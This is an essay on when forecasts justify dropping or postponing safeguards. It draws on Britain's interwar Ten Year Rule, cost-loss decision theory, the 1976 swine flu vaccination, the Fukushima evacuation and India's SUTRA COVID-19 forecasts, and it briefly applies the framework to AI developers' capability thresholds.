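# When a forecast justifies standing down a safeguard, and what it costs to be wrong

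## What it means to stand down a safeguard on a forecast

Governments and companies pay for vaccine stockpiles, empty space behind dams, spare factories and security guards to protect against things that may never happen. They sometimes give up one of these protections, or put off building it, because they expect the danger to be small or a long way off. Under the Ten Year Rule, for example, British governments from 1919 to 1932 planned the armed forces on the assumption that no major war would come for ten years. Britain went to war with Germany about seven and a half years after they dropped the assumption.

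### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919, nine months after the armistice, the Cabinet told the defence departments to revise their estimates on the assumption that Britain and its empire would fight no "great war" for a decade. Peden (2009), in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939*, describes the rule's purpose as helping the chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, get the cuts he needed to balance his budget. When an MP asked in February 1924 whether the new government stood by the instruction, the prime minister replied that it had "not had occasion specifically to revise" it (Hansard, 1924). He added that, under the original instruction, the services should still provide for expanding their trained units in an emergency.

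In 1928 Winston Churchill, by then chancellor, secured a stronger version. The Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* stated the new assumption that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". The Committee of Imperial Defence, a body of ministers and experts that advised the Cabinet, would review the assumption every year. Its secretary had to remind the prime minister of the review, and any department that thought circumstances had changed had to ask for an earlier one.

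Those provisions are sensible, but the words "at any given date" caused a problem. The 1919 forecast covered a fixed period ending in August 1929, and it came true. The 1928 version restarted the ten years every day, so nobody could show it was wrong until a war broke out. Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, which means the assumption was correct until early September 1929 and wrong for the next two and a half years, until the Cabinet dropped it.

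*Introductory*, Michael Postan's opening chapter in an official history of British war production (1952), describes how little Britain spent on arms in the decade to 1933. Spending on weapons and warlike stores averaged about £23 million a year across all three services, and the Army's share was about £2 million. Spending on new warships fell from £9 million in the year to March 1928 to £4.8 million four years later. Royal Air Force spending rose over the decade, but at the start of 1934 the force still had only 42 of the 52 home squadrons that the government had promised in 1923. The number of great armament firms in Britain fell from at least four in 1913 to one in 1934, and Westland, an aircraft maker, at one point tried to survive by making stainless steel beer barrels.

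Planning declined along with the factories. *Between the Wars*, a chapter of Hancock and Gowing's official history of the war economy (1949), reports that in 1928 the officials responsible for military supply asked what sort of war they should prepare for, including whether the ground would be mountainous or level and the climate hot or cold. The Committee of Imperial Defence could not tell them, because officially there was no war to prepare for.

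The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan's attacks in Manchuria and Shanghai, but this did not in itself restore any defences. According to Postan's next chapter, *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, officials began to discuss Germany as a potential enemy by the middle of 1933, the Cabinet resolved in autumn 1934 to make good the deficiencies within five years, and the first real expansion of the air force was approved in February 1936. That scheme called for more than 8,000 new aircraft over three years. Two-thirds of the way through, the RAF had received 4,500, about 3,000 of which came from earlier orders and were not the most advanced types.

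Historians dispute how much of this the rule caused. *Myths of appeasement* (Prospect, 2006) argues that Britain never disarmed. Defence spending stayed roughly level from 1924 to 1934 after correcting for the rising value of the pound, the Royal Navy outclassed every other navy in Europe, and in 1940 Britain built about 50 per cent more aircraft than Germany. *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26* (Ferris, 1989) found that Churchill cut the services' estimates far less than the chancellors before and after him, and that he trimmed planned programmes rather than existing strength. *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule* (Bell, 2010) argues that the rule had only a slight effect. *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments* (Packard, 2009) argues that the weakness of the arms industry has been exaggerated, and that the surviving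 firms had become a fairly efficient core for emergency expansion.

Some of Postan's evidence has other explanations. The state had disposed of nearly all its wartime munitions factories by 1923, which looks more like ordinary demobilisation than a bet on ten years of peace, and the shipyards lost skilled men because of a commercial slump. The two camps also use different measures. Prospect looks at the whole defence budget, while Postan looks at purchases of weapons and stores, and a level budget is compatible with ageing guns. Both agree that the Army was weak. The narrow claim that holds up best is that the government, after changing its mind, could not quickly get back what it had let go. *Structural Changes, from the Ministry of Munitions to the Principal Supply Officers*, a chapter of the naval history *Planning and Profits* (2018), reports that by 1937 shortages of skills and plant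 were delaying rearmament, with large guns and armour plate among the worst bottlenecks.

### Safeguards, stand-downs and the two errors

A safeguard is any measure kept in place to prevent or limit harm, such as a stockpile, a vaccine, a flood reserve, a security control or a legal duty. A stand-down is a decision to do without all or part of a safeguard, either permanently or temporarily. Stand-downs take five forms, and interwar Britain has an example of each, though not all of them resulted from the Ten Year Rule.

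| Form of stand-down | What the decision-maker does | Interwar example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Ends the safeguard | The state gave up all but one of its wartime munitions factories by 1923 |
| Shrink | Keeps less of it | The Woolwich arsenal went from 65,000 workers in 1918 to under 7,000 in 1933 |
| Postpone | Puts off its start or its growth | The air force promised in 1923 was still ten squadrons short in 1934 |
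| Not renew | Lets it lapse or wear out | The Navy replaced fewer ageing destroyers and submarines than the treaties allowed |
| Not switch on | Has it ready and leaves it unused | The Army had a design for a modern anti-tank gun in the early 1930s and ordered none until December 1935 |

The forms differ in how easily an outsider can see them. Newspapers report a factory closure, but when a ministry doesn't order a gun, there is no immediate change and nobody has to announce anything. This is part of why the historians can disagree, because a chancellor who cuts only planned programmes leaves no drop in strength to find. People in other fields also stand down safeguards. Health authorities withdrew one component of the oral polio vaccine in 2016, and the operators of Lake Mendocino, a Californian reservoir, keep less space empty for floodwater when forecasters expect no storm.

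The decision whether to stand down a safeguard can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful stand-down gives up a safeguard that turns out to be needed, and needless retention keeps one that turns out not to be. *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (Tinline, 2026) describes how British ministers faced both risks in 1935. Rearming too fast might wreck the economy for a war that never came, while rearming too slowly would leave the country exposed and Germany emboldened. Neville Chamberlain, chancellor and later prime minister, was more afraid of damaging the economy. His caution had some benefits, as Britain avoided an economic crash and put its money into air defence, including radar, but the country was vulnerable in 1940.

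Keeping a safeguard needlessly can do more than waste money, since a safeguard bought too early can be the wrong one. In 1934 the Air Staff did not want large numbers of the aircraft then on sale, because better types were coming soon and the squadrons would have had to keep using the old ones.

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast has been shown to be reliable, which may be much shorter than the period the forecast covers. A Cabinet can assume ten years of peace, but one success, from 1919 to 1929, is weak evidence that anybody can foresee peace that far ahead.

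Restoration time is the time it takes to notice that a safeguard is needed again, decide to bring it back, and put it to work. In Britain, noticing took more than a year after March 1932, deciding continued into 1936, and the work was unfinished when war began. Part of that delay was a choice, because until March 1938 the government would not let rearmament orders take priority over ordinary business. Postan thinks it would have overridden the industrial limits earlier if war had seemed closer. So restoration time depends on how frightened the people in charge are, as well as on machinery and skilled labour. If restoration takes longer than the forecast horizon, the warning comes too late to be useful.

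### Why budgets favour cutting

A finance minister sees the cost of keeping an unneeded safeguard in every year's budget. Wrongly standing one down saves money at first, and the harm may by luck never happen, or may come years later under another minister.

Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and completely prevents a disaster that would cost £2 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of striking in any given year. Without the safeguard the expected loss is £20 million a year, so cutting it is a mistake. Yet the chance of ten years passing without the disaster is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90 per cent, and the minister who made the cut could then point to £100 million saved and no harm done. That record would look like proof that the forecast was right, although it is likely even if the forecast was wrong.

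There is also pressure to keep a safeguard, because the people who run it usually know most about the danger and their jobs and budgets depend on it. If nothing happens, they can say that the safeguard prevented it, which is hard to disprove for something like deterrence. Postan, though critical of the interwar cuts, still calls Treasury control a brake on military extravagance and "on the whole, a salutary" one. But officials consider the case for restraint every year when they set the budget, and they have no similar regular occasion to consider a harm that has not happened yet.

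### Forecast, cost or neglect

Three kinds of decision can look identical from outside, because each ends with the safeguard gone and a reassuring forecast on file. In a forecast-driven stand-down, people remove the safeguard because of the forecast and would have kept it if the forecast had been worse. In a cost-driven stand-down, they decide to cut the safeguard to save money, then find a forecast to justify the cut. In a neglectful stand-down, nobody weighs the matter, and an old assumption stays in force.

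The Ten Year Rule was each of these at different times. According to Peden, it began as a cost-driven measure, a forecast adopted so that a chancellor could get his cuts. The prime minister's answer of 1924 is closer to neglect, since his government had inherited the assumption and had found no occasion to examine it. Churchill's position in the later 1920s is harder to classify. He wanted savings, but he also seems to have believed the forecast. The International Churchill Society (2012) quotes his letter to the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, asking "why should there be a war with Japan?" Sincerity is a poor test, however, because people who need a forecast to be true often believe it.

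A better test is to ask what forecast would have changed the decision. If the decision-maker named one beforehand, the forecast probably drove the decision. If the savings target came before the forecast, or if the office that wanted the money also wrote the forecast, cost is the more likely reason. The reason determines which remedy is worth trying. Better forecasting helps only if the forecast influenced the decision. If the safeguard lapsed through neglect, the remedy is a mandatory review. If it was cut to save money, the remedy is an open argument about money, which those who made the cut may deserve to win. A government in the depths of the Depression could reasonably accept more risk than a rich one, provided it admitted that it was doing so.

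### The same decision in AI

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. The more capable these models are, the more dangerous they can be. A model that writes software well may help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and one that understands biology may help somebody make a pathogen. Strong safeguards against these uses are expensive and slow the product down, so developers tie them to what a model can do. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Developers check whether a model has reached a threshold by running capability evaluations, which are tests such as having the model find and exploit flaws in software. If the results are low enough, the developer makes a rule-out argument, which is a case that the model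 has not reached the threshold and that the stronger safeguard is not yet required.

In the terms of the table, that is a decision not to switch on, the form that outsiders find hardest to see.

Evaluations measure models that already exist, but many safeguards take longer to build than a model takes to train. For those safeguards, the developer has to rely on a capability forecast, which predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date or how fast they will improve. For example, a company might need eighteen months to secure its models against theft by a foreign intelligence service. If it expects to reach the capability level that requires this security in four years, it can wait two and a half years before starting. If it actually reaches that level in one year, the security will be six months late even if work starts today. Legislators have to make the same calculation with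 longer delays. Developers and legislators who expect slow progress will therefore leave safeguards off, while expecting fast progress leads them to adopt safeguards early and accept burdens that may prove unnecessary.

In the 1920s the British Treasury forecast the behaviour of foreign governments, whereas a frontier developer forecasts the ability of its own future products. The developer also pays for the safeguards itself and loses sales if it holds a product back. Every time it stands down a safeguard on a forecast, it therefore has to answer the suspicion that it made the decision because of cost and then produced the forecast to justify it.

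### The checks, in order

Anyone making or judging a decision to stand down a safeguard can work through five questions. Their order matters because failing an early one can make the later answers irrelevant.

1. How low does the risk have to be? The break-even risk is the probability of harm at which keeping the safeguard costs as much as it is expected to save. In the £10 million example it is 0.5 per cent a year. A forecast that cannot distinguish risks above that figure from risks below it cannot settle the matter.
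2. Has this forecaster been right before, about this kind of event, this far ahead?
3. What if the reasoning itself is wrong? Model error is the chance that the assumptions behind a forecast are mistaken, over and above the uncertainty that the forecaster reports. For very small risks it can be larger than the risk under discussion.
4. Could the safeguard come back in time, counting the months that people spend noticing and arguing?
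5. What observation would reverse the decision, who is watching for it, and did they write it down beforehand?

An AI safeguard has to pass the same five tests. Before anyone can judge a particular proposal to relax a control, they need a record of how capability forecasts have turned out for the second test, and a close look at the thresholds and rule-out arguments that developers use for the fifth.

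## Working out how low the risk must be

The first check is how low the risk must be, and weather forecasters have had a method for it since the 1920s. Suppose a council decides each winter evening whether to grit its roads. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms, while leaving the roads ungritted costs L if ice forms and nothing otherwise. If the probability of ice is p, not gritting costs p × L on average. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the standard rule that the council should grit whenever this is more than C, which means whenever p is higher than C divided by L.

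That figure is often low. In the studies that Richardson collects, the ratio of cost to loss is 0.125 for gritting roads, 0.03 for drying raisins, and between 0.01 and 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft. A raisin grower should therefore protect the crop even when the chance of rain is only 3 per cent, which most people would consider a dry forecast.

### The break-even risk

Whoever runs a standing safeguard pays for it by the year, and it seldom prevents the whole loss. Write e for the share of the loss that it does prevent. It then saves p × e × L a year on average, and is worth keeping while

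p × e × L > C

The break-even risk is therefore C ÷ (e × L). Richardson's general version of the weather rule also divides the cost of acting by the part of the loss that acting can prevent.

Suppose a flood barrier costs £2 million a year, a flood would cost £1,000 million, and the barrier would prevent 80 per cent of that loss. The break-even risk is 2 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.25 per cent a year. Even a 1 per cent risk justifies keeping the barrier, because it is four times the break-even figure. At that risk, the barrier saves £8 million a year on average and costs £2 million. The same forecast could support standing the barrier down if the barrier cost more or prevented less of the loss, or if a flood would cost less.

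| Case | C per year | L | e | Break-even risk per year | Decision if the risk is 1% per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood barrier as above | £2m | £1,000m | 0.8 | 0.25% | Keep |
| Half as effective | £2m | £1,000m | 0.4 | 0.5% | Keep |
| Five times the cost | £10m | £1,000m | 0.8 | 1.25% | Stand down |
| A tenth of the loss | £2m | £100m | 0.8 | 2.5% | Stand down |

The periods are easy to mix up. A risk of 1 per cent over ten years is about 0.1 per cent a year, which is below the barrier's break-even risk, so the owner should stand the barrier down. "A 1 per cent chance of a flood" can therefore justify either keeping the barrier or standing it down, depending on the period the forecast covers.

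Owners can also overestimate e. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning, to the weather rule. Suppose a flood siren costs its owner the same whether or not anyone listens. If half the town ignores it, e is half what the engineers assumed and the break-even risk doubles.

A proposal to shrink a safeguard needs its own calculation, covering only the part to be removed. Suppose closing half the barrier's gates saves £1 million a year and lowers e from 0.8 to 0.7. The owner gives up £100 million of protection, so the break-even risk for those gates is 1 per cent. At a forecast risk of 0.5 per cent, closing half the gates would be sensible, but scrapping the whole barrier would be a mistake.

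A low break-even risk also makes it harder for a forecast to be useful. Richardson tested yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead, made by the European weather centre ECMWF in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40 per cent of the benefit of perfect forecasts. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. Forecasts that gave probabilities helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose the level of risk at which to act. Most people who run safeguards against rare disasters have ratios far below 0.2, so a forecaster who only says "it won't happen", and is usually right, may be no use to them.

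Experience alone can rarely show that a risk is low enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk of a disaster is below 0.25 per cent, a forecaster relying only on past experience would need about 1,200 years in a row without one. Forecasts of such small risks therefore have to rely on reasoning about causes, and that reasoning may be wrong.

The rule minimises average cost, which suits a council that grits its roads every winter better than a town that one flood would ruin. Richardson notes that people who fear a large loss will pay for protection at a lower probability than the rule gives, and thinks most users are probably like this. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculated the difference for a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty and costs a tenth of the loss to guard against. Average losses were lowest when the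 forecaster gave false alarms on 8 per cent of harmless days, but losses in the worst months were lowest at 23 per cent.

### When the decision cannot be undone

So far the owner has been free to change course every year, but some stand-downs are permanent or nearly so, as when a firm dismisses the only people who know how to make something. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this kind of choice using the example of whether to preserve land or develop it permanently. They found that keeping a choice open has a value of its own if better information is expected. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value.

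In a two-year example, a safeguard again costs £2 million a year and would prevent £800 million of loss, but this time nobody can rebuild it once it has gone. There is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real, in which case the risk is 1 per cent a year, and an 80 per cent chance that there is no danger. A study will establish which is true at the end of the first year. The average risk is 0.2 per cent a year, below the break-even figure of 0.25 per cent, so following the simple rule would mean standing the safeguard down now.

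| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 if the danger is real (20%) | Year 2 if there is none (80%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand down now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep for both years regardless | −£0.4m | +£6m | −£2m | −£0.8m |
| Keep for one year, then decide | −£0.4m | +£6m | 0 | +£0.8m |

Waiting costs £0.4 million on average in the first year. In return, the owner gets a one-in-five chance of learning that the safeguard is worth £6 million more than it costs in the second year, and that chance is worth £1.2 million on average. If q is the chance that the danger is real, keeping the safeguard brings a net 8q − 2 in the first year and 6q in the second (in £ millions). The total is positive when q is above one in seven, so the break-even risk for the first year falls from 0.25 to about 0.14 per cent.

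This result holds even if the owner cares only about the average outcome. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value exists without risk aversion and is never negative. An owner who waits for information can always make the choice they would have made without it, and sometimes they will see a better one.

This argument for keeping a safeguard holds only if somebody is going to learn something in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that there is nothing to gain by delay if the ignorance cannot be resolved. The argument also depends on the cost of rebuilding. If the owner in the example could rebuild the safeguard at the start of the second year for less than £2 million, standing it down at once would be the better choice.

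Irreversibility can also be a reason to delay building a safeguard, because money that a government spends on a new sea wall is gone even if the sea never rises. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where the spending and the warming are both hard to reverse. Option value therefore tends to favour keeping an existing safeguard that would be hard to replace. It gives much less support to building an expensive new one early, especially if better designs are coming, as the Air Staff thought in 1934.

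There is little evidence on how much option value matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, a similar measure came to more than 75 per cent of what people would pay, but only 158 people took part. An owner who has not yet estimated C, e and L carefully should probably do that before estimating option value.

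### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Under the cost-loss rule, the forecaster supplies p, and the owner supplies the costs and makes the decision. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether these roles can be separated.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends, he wrote, on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake" (quoted in Jeffrey, 1956, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*). Suppose tests on a sample make it equally probable that a batch of roller-skate ball bearings is sound and that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A sensible person might pass the bearings and reject the vaccine. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting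 a hypothesis inductive risk.

Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that the stakes matter, but thought the scientist should report a probability and leave the decision to the people who will use the result. A doctor may want the vaccine for children, and a vet may want it for monkeys. A single verdict that the batch is safe or unsafe cannot suit both, because a mistake would have different consequences for each. The weather rule works the same way, since each user applies their own threshold to the same forecast.

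Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent must accept the hypothesis that it is 90 per cent, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he admitted that the difficulties with his view might be fatal.

Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* applies the argument to laboratory research. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, and regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists read the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. A contractor assembled the 1990 panel at the paper industry's request. Its seven members could not agree, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

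Pathologists can make dioxin look safer than it is by calling every doubtful growth harmless, or more dangerous by calling them all cancerous. Hiding which rats had received which dose would normally help, but it could not here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. Douglas argues that the pathologists therefore had to weigh the harm to public health from one error against the cost of needless regulation from the other. Somebody has already made choices of this sort by the time a regulator receives a probability.

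Steele similarly argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers cannot, for practical reasons, avoid value judgments when they communicate their results. Jeffrey still has defenders, who want the estimate of risk to aim only at accuracy and values to enter openly when the decision is made.

Somebody judging a stand-down can combine the two positions. Jeffrey is right that a forecaster should give a probability, since "the risk is negligible" relies on an unstated threshold that the forecaster may have chosen without knowing what the safeguard costs or protects. But the probability may still be skewed in one direction, as Douglas argues. The person judging the stand-down can ask how the forecaster treated the doubtful cases and have the calculation redone with them treated the other way. If both results fall on the same side of the break-even risk, the skew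 does not affect the decision.

Douglas also explains how the phrase "no effect observed" can mislead. The Dow study had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to reveal the effect if a dose had given cancer to an extra 1 per cent of them. Finding no effect in a study of that size cannot show that a risk is below 0.25 per cent.

### When the safeguard does the harm

Some safeguards injure people, which weakens the case for keeping them. The examples so far may seem to favour keeping safeguards because they weigh a modest cost against a disaster. If H is the harm a safeguard does in an average year, the break-even risk becomes (C + H) ÷ (e × L). If the £2 million safeguard also did £6 million of harm a year, its break-even risk would rise from 0.25 to 1 per cent.

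The American swine flu programme of 1976 is the best-known case. In February an influenza virus resembling the 1918 pandemic virus turned up among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and blood tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 of them. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an account by two of the officials who ran the response. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus. Manufacturers had just finished making the next season's vaccine, and if they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months.

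On 13 March officials gave the health secretary four options, ranging from leaving matters to the market to offering vaccine to the whole population. In their memo they recommended the last, arguing that "the Administration can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This is a cost-loss argument in which the cost is money and the loss is death and illness. The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks.

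The epidemic never came. In the autumn, doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports 1,098 patients nationwide from October to January, 532 of them recently vaccinated. Some of the vaccinated patients would have fallen ill anyway. The estimated excess among adults was just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which suggests roughly 400 extra cases. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* puts the deaths at 25, while History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons* puts them above 30.

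So the memo had left out the possibility that unnecessary vaccination could also cause unnecessary death and illness. Officials had some excuse. The armed forces had used vaccines containing a related strain for years without any documented harm, and a side effect this rare appears only after millions of people have been vaccinated.

It is harder to say whether the decision was wrong when they made it. Suppose a mild pandemic would have killed one American in 5,000, and the vaccine would have prevented half of those deaths. In a pandemic, each million vaccinations would then have saved 100 lives and caused less than one death from Guillain-Barré syndrome. The break-even risk of a pandemic was therefore under 1 per cent, counting only deaths. The officials' advisers thought a pandemic was a real possibility, so by this measure vaccinating people was better than doing nothing.

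One member of the advisory committee wanted the government to make and stockpile the vaccine instead. Because of the roosters, making vaccine kept open the option of vaccinating, without giving injections that could not be undone. Sencer and Millar reply that officials feared the disease would spread faster than they could vaccinate people once it appeared elsewhere. This is a serious concern, since it took ten weeks to reach 45 million people. But somebody could have examined that claim about speed at the time, and the outcome suggests that the lone adviser deserved a longer hearing. Sencer and Millar themselves say the decision to begin vaccinating is "worthy of serious question and debate", though they still think it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

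Japan made both kinds of error in the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, if critics of the evacuation are right. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had not acted on its own estimates of a larger tsunami, and the accident that followed drove people from their homes for years. Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* (2026) lists about 160,000 evacuees in May 2012, including people who left areas outside the official zones. According to Adnkronos' *26,000 People Still Evacuated 15 Years after Tohoku Triple Disaster* (2026), the earthquake and tsunami directly killed 15,901 people, and by the end of 2025 officials had linked another 3,810 deaths to the disaster's indirect effects.

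Those 3,810 deaths come from the whole disaster, including towns where the tsunami destroyed homes, so they don't measure how many people the nuclear evacuation killed. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) also reports problems with how officials certify such deaths, and describes the severe mental and physical strain of long evacuation. *Changes in long-term life expectancy and years of life lost* (2025), a study of deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, reports that prolonged evacuation raises the risk of disease and makes health care harder to get. The evidence supports the claim that long evacuation kills some people, but it doesn't show how many lives a shorter one would have saved.

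An evacuation order is a safeguard that does more harm the longer it lasts. In the first days officials know little about the radiation and can learn a lot by waiting, so option value is a reason to evacuate most people. After a year they have measurements, and each further year away does more damage. The break-even risk also differs between people. Under the same radiation forecast, the journey is far more dangerous for a frail hospital patient than for a healthy adult, so the patient may be safer staying put.

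### Precaution without limit

Under the cost-loss rule, the break-even risk falls almost to zero if the assumed loss, L, is large enough. If the flood would cost £1 trillion, for example, the barrier's break-even risk is 1 in 400,000 a year, and no forecaster could show that the true risk is lower. Anyone could therefore justify keeping any safeguard for ever by assuming a big enough disaster. The problem is acute for AI, where the losses people discuss run up to human extinction.

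Critics have made a related complaint about the precautionary principle, which many legal systems have adopted in some form. In its strongest version, people who create a potential risk must prove that it is acceptable, and the state must regulate even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. In 1976 the principle would have required the vaccine, because a pandemic was possible, and also forbidden it, because nobody had ruled out rare side effects.

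Jeffrey had found a similar fault in the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. He wrote that following it means acting as though Nature had picked the odds to hurt you. He accepted that this much caution is sometimes warranted, but said that nobody had explained when. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, similarly concedes that it can be worth paying to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance.

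One reply to the objection is that no loss is infinite. Stephenson uses this point to show that the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss cannot fall to zero, so for a rare enough event, never protecting is cheaper on average than always protecting. This is correct but of little practical help, because if the loss could be as large as a country's entire wealth, the break-even risk may still be too small for anyone to test a forecast against.

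Insisting that each imagined loss have its own probability helps more. The 1 per cent forecast was for a flood costing £1,000 million and doesn't apply to one costing a thousand times as much. If the chance of the larger flood is 1 in 10 million a year, it adds only £80,000 a year to the barrier's expected benefit. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it adds £8 million, which is enough to justify the barrier by itself. Neither probability can come from experience, so the dispute remains, but the person who imagined the disaster has to defend a number.

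People who want the safeguard gone must also give probabilities for the disasters they count. A critic can imagine that keeping any safeguard would be ruinous, as Chamberlain did with rearmament. If both sides may count disasters without giving probabilities, the calculation cannot settle whether to keep the safeguard. Budgets are also limited. A government that spends £2 million on the barrier cannot spend it on a hospital, and if the hospital would save more, the barrier should go even though it passes the cost-loss test on its own.

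Option value also justifies keeping a doubtful safeguard, but only while somebody is finding out whether the danger is real, and only if the answer could change the decision. In the two-year example, the owner keeps the safeguard for one year, reads the study, and then stands it down four times out of five.

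## Checking the forecaster's record, with cases from COVID-19

A break-even risk is useful only if the forecaster can tell whether the true risk is above or below it. The second check is therefore the forecaster's record. COVID-19 provides good cases because governments relied on forecasts throughout the pandemic and usually learned within weeks whether the forecasts were right.

Anyone offered a forecast as a reason to stand down a safeguard can ask four questions.

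- How accurate has this forecaster been this far ahead?
- How often have outcomes fallen inside the ranges the forecaster gave?
- Does the forecast assume that conditions stay the same, and that the safeguard itself stays in place?
- What do other forecasters expect, and has the decision-maker listened to them?

GAO's *Infectious Disease Modeling* (2020), a review by the US Congress's audit office, lists validation, which means comparing a model's results with real events, among four steps already commonly recognised in modelling. It also found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had not provided all the details needed to reproduce the results of four of the ten models reviewed. Without those details, outsiders cannot properly check a model's forecasts.

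### India's supermodel

In 2020 India's Department of Science and Technology appointed a committee to produce a national "supermodel" of the epidemic. M. Vidyasagar of IIT Hyderabad chaired the committee, which included the mathematician Manindra Agrawal of IIT Kanpur. Their model later became known as SUTRA.

In October 2020 the Covid-19 Supermodel Committee announced that India had passed its peak. Its slides, *National Supermodel of COVID-19 with Projections*, included a condition that the pandemic had "peaked, but only if sufficient protective measures continue". The committee projected that, with the precautions then in force, India would have about 10.5 million symptomatic infections in total by February 2021, and few people would still be ill. If everybody dropped their precautions, the total would be 17.6 million. In the slides, the committee made a case for standing down lockdowns,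 which it described as undesirable by that stage, and keeping personal protection, which it described as essential.

By late February the forecast was clearly failing. The committee had expected fewer than 40,000 active infections by the end of the month, and India had 152,895. The Hindu's *Second national wave of infections unlikely, says expert* (2021) made that comparison and also reported Agrawal's prediction of 300,000 to 500,000 more cases over the next ten weeks. India was already recording 13,000 to 16,000 cases a day, so even the higher figure required the daily average to fall to about 7,000.

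Telangana Today's *We are in the endgame of pandemic in India* (2021) reported that Harsh Vardhan, India's health minister, told a medical conference on 7 March that the country had reached the pandemic's "end game". The next day the Indian Medical Association warned that such political statements gave people a false sense of security, according to Scroll.in. The authorities had already removed some safeguards. They dismantled a 1,000-bed COVID-19 hospital near Delhi airport in February and reopened it in April with 500 beds, according to Deccan Herald's *How government's false narratives fuelled the second Covid-19 wave* (2021).

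The committee gave the government another forecast on 2 April. A month later, Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar said in a statement, *Scientists working on SUTRA model for charting trajectory of COVID-19*, that they had predicted a peak of around 100,000 cases a day by the third week of April, and admitted that this was incorrect. India passed 100,000 cases a day within a week of the forecast. At the end of April it recorded 386,452 cases in one day, more than the lower of Agrawal's February figures for the whole ten weeks. The wave peaked in early May at just over 400,000 cases a day.

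### Why the model was wrong

The model's central equation, given by Agrawal, Kanitkar and colleagues (2021), in *SUTRA*, can be simplified to

new infections per day = b × A × (1 − I ÷ R)

Here A is the number of people currently infectious, and b is the contact rate, the number of people each of them would infect in a day if nobody were immune. I is the number of people infected so far, and R is the number of people the epidemic has been able to reach. As I approaches R, fewer people are left to infect and the epidemic dies down.

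Most infected Indians never took a test, so the modellers had to estimate I. Agrawal told The Hindu in February that about 60 per cent of the population had been exposed. The national antibody survey, which finished on 8 January, found 21 per cent. Agrawal reasonably replied that antibodies can fade while immunity remains. But the committee's slides show that the model's estimate was already twice the survey's in August, and almost three times the survey's by February.

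When the modellers later fitted SUTRA to the winter survey, they estimated that India had detected one infection in 32. Eleven million confirmed cases then imply about 350 million infections, or a quarter of the population, so 75 per cent of Indians were still susceptible, not 40 per cent. Agrawal has suggested that an early survey misled the model. *After Centre Ignored INSACOG Warning, Surge Undoes ‘Supermodel’ Predictions* (The Wire, 2021) reports that the survey put exposure at 0.73 per cent in mid-2020 and that Agrawal now thinks the true figure was much lower.

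The forecast also depended on b and R staying the same. By the modellers' later estimates, b began rising around 11 February, two weeks before Agrawal's interview, and doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. With a quarter of the country infected and the old values of b and R, each infectious person would have infected about 0.08 others a day. In the model, a tenth of infectious people recover each day, so the epidemic was shrinking. With the new value of b, the figure was about 0.17, and the epidemic grew. Then in April, R rose from 46 to 83 per cent of the population.

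Agrawal and colleagues attribute both changes to the Delta variant, a more contagious form of the virus, although b also rises when people stop taking precautions. Another forecaster who had been optimistic, writing in ThePrint, thought changes in behaviour mattered more than new strains.

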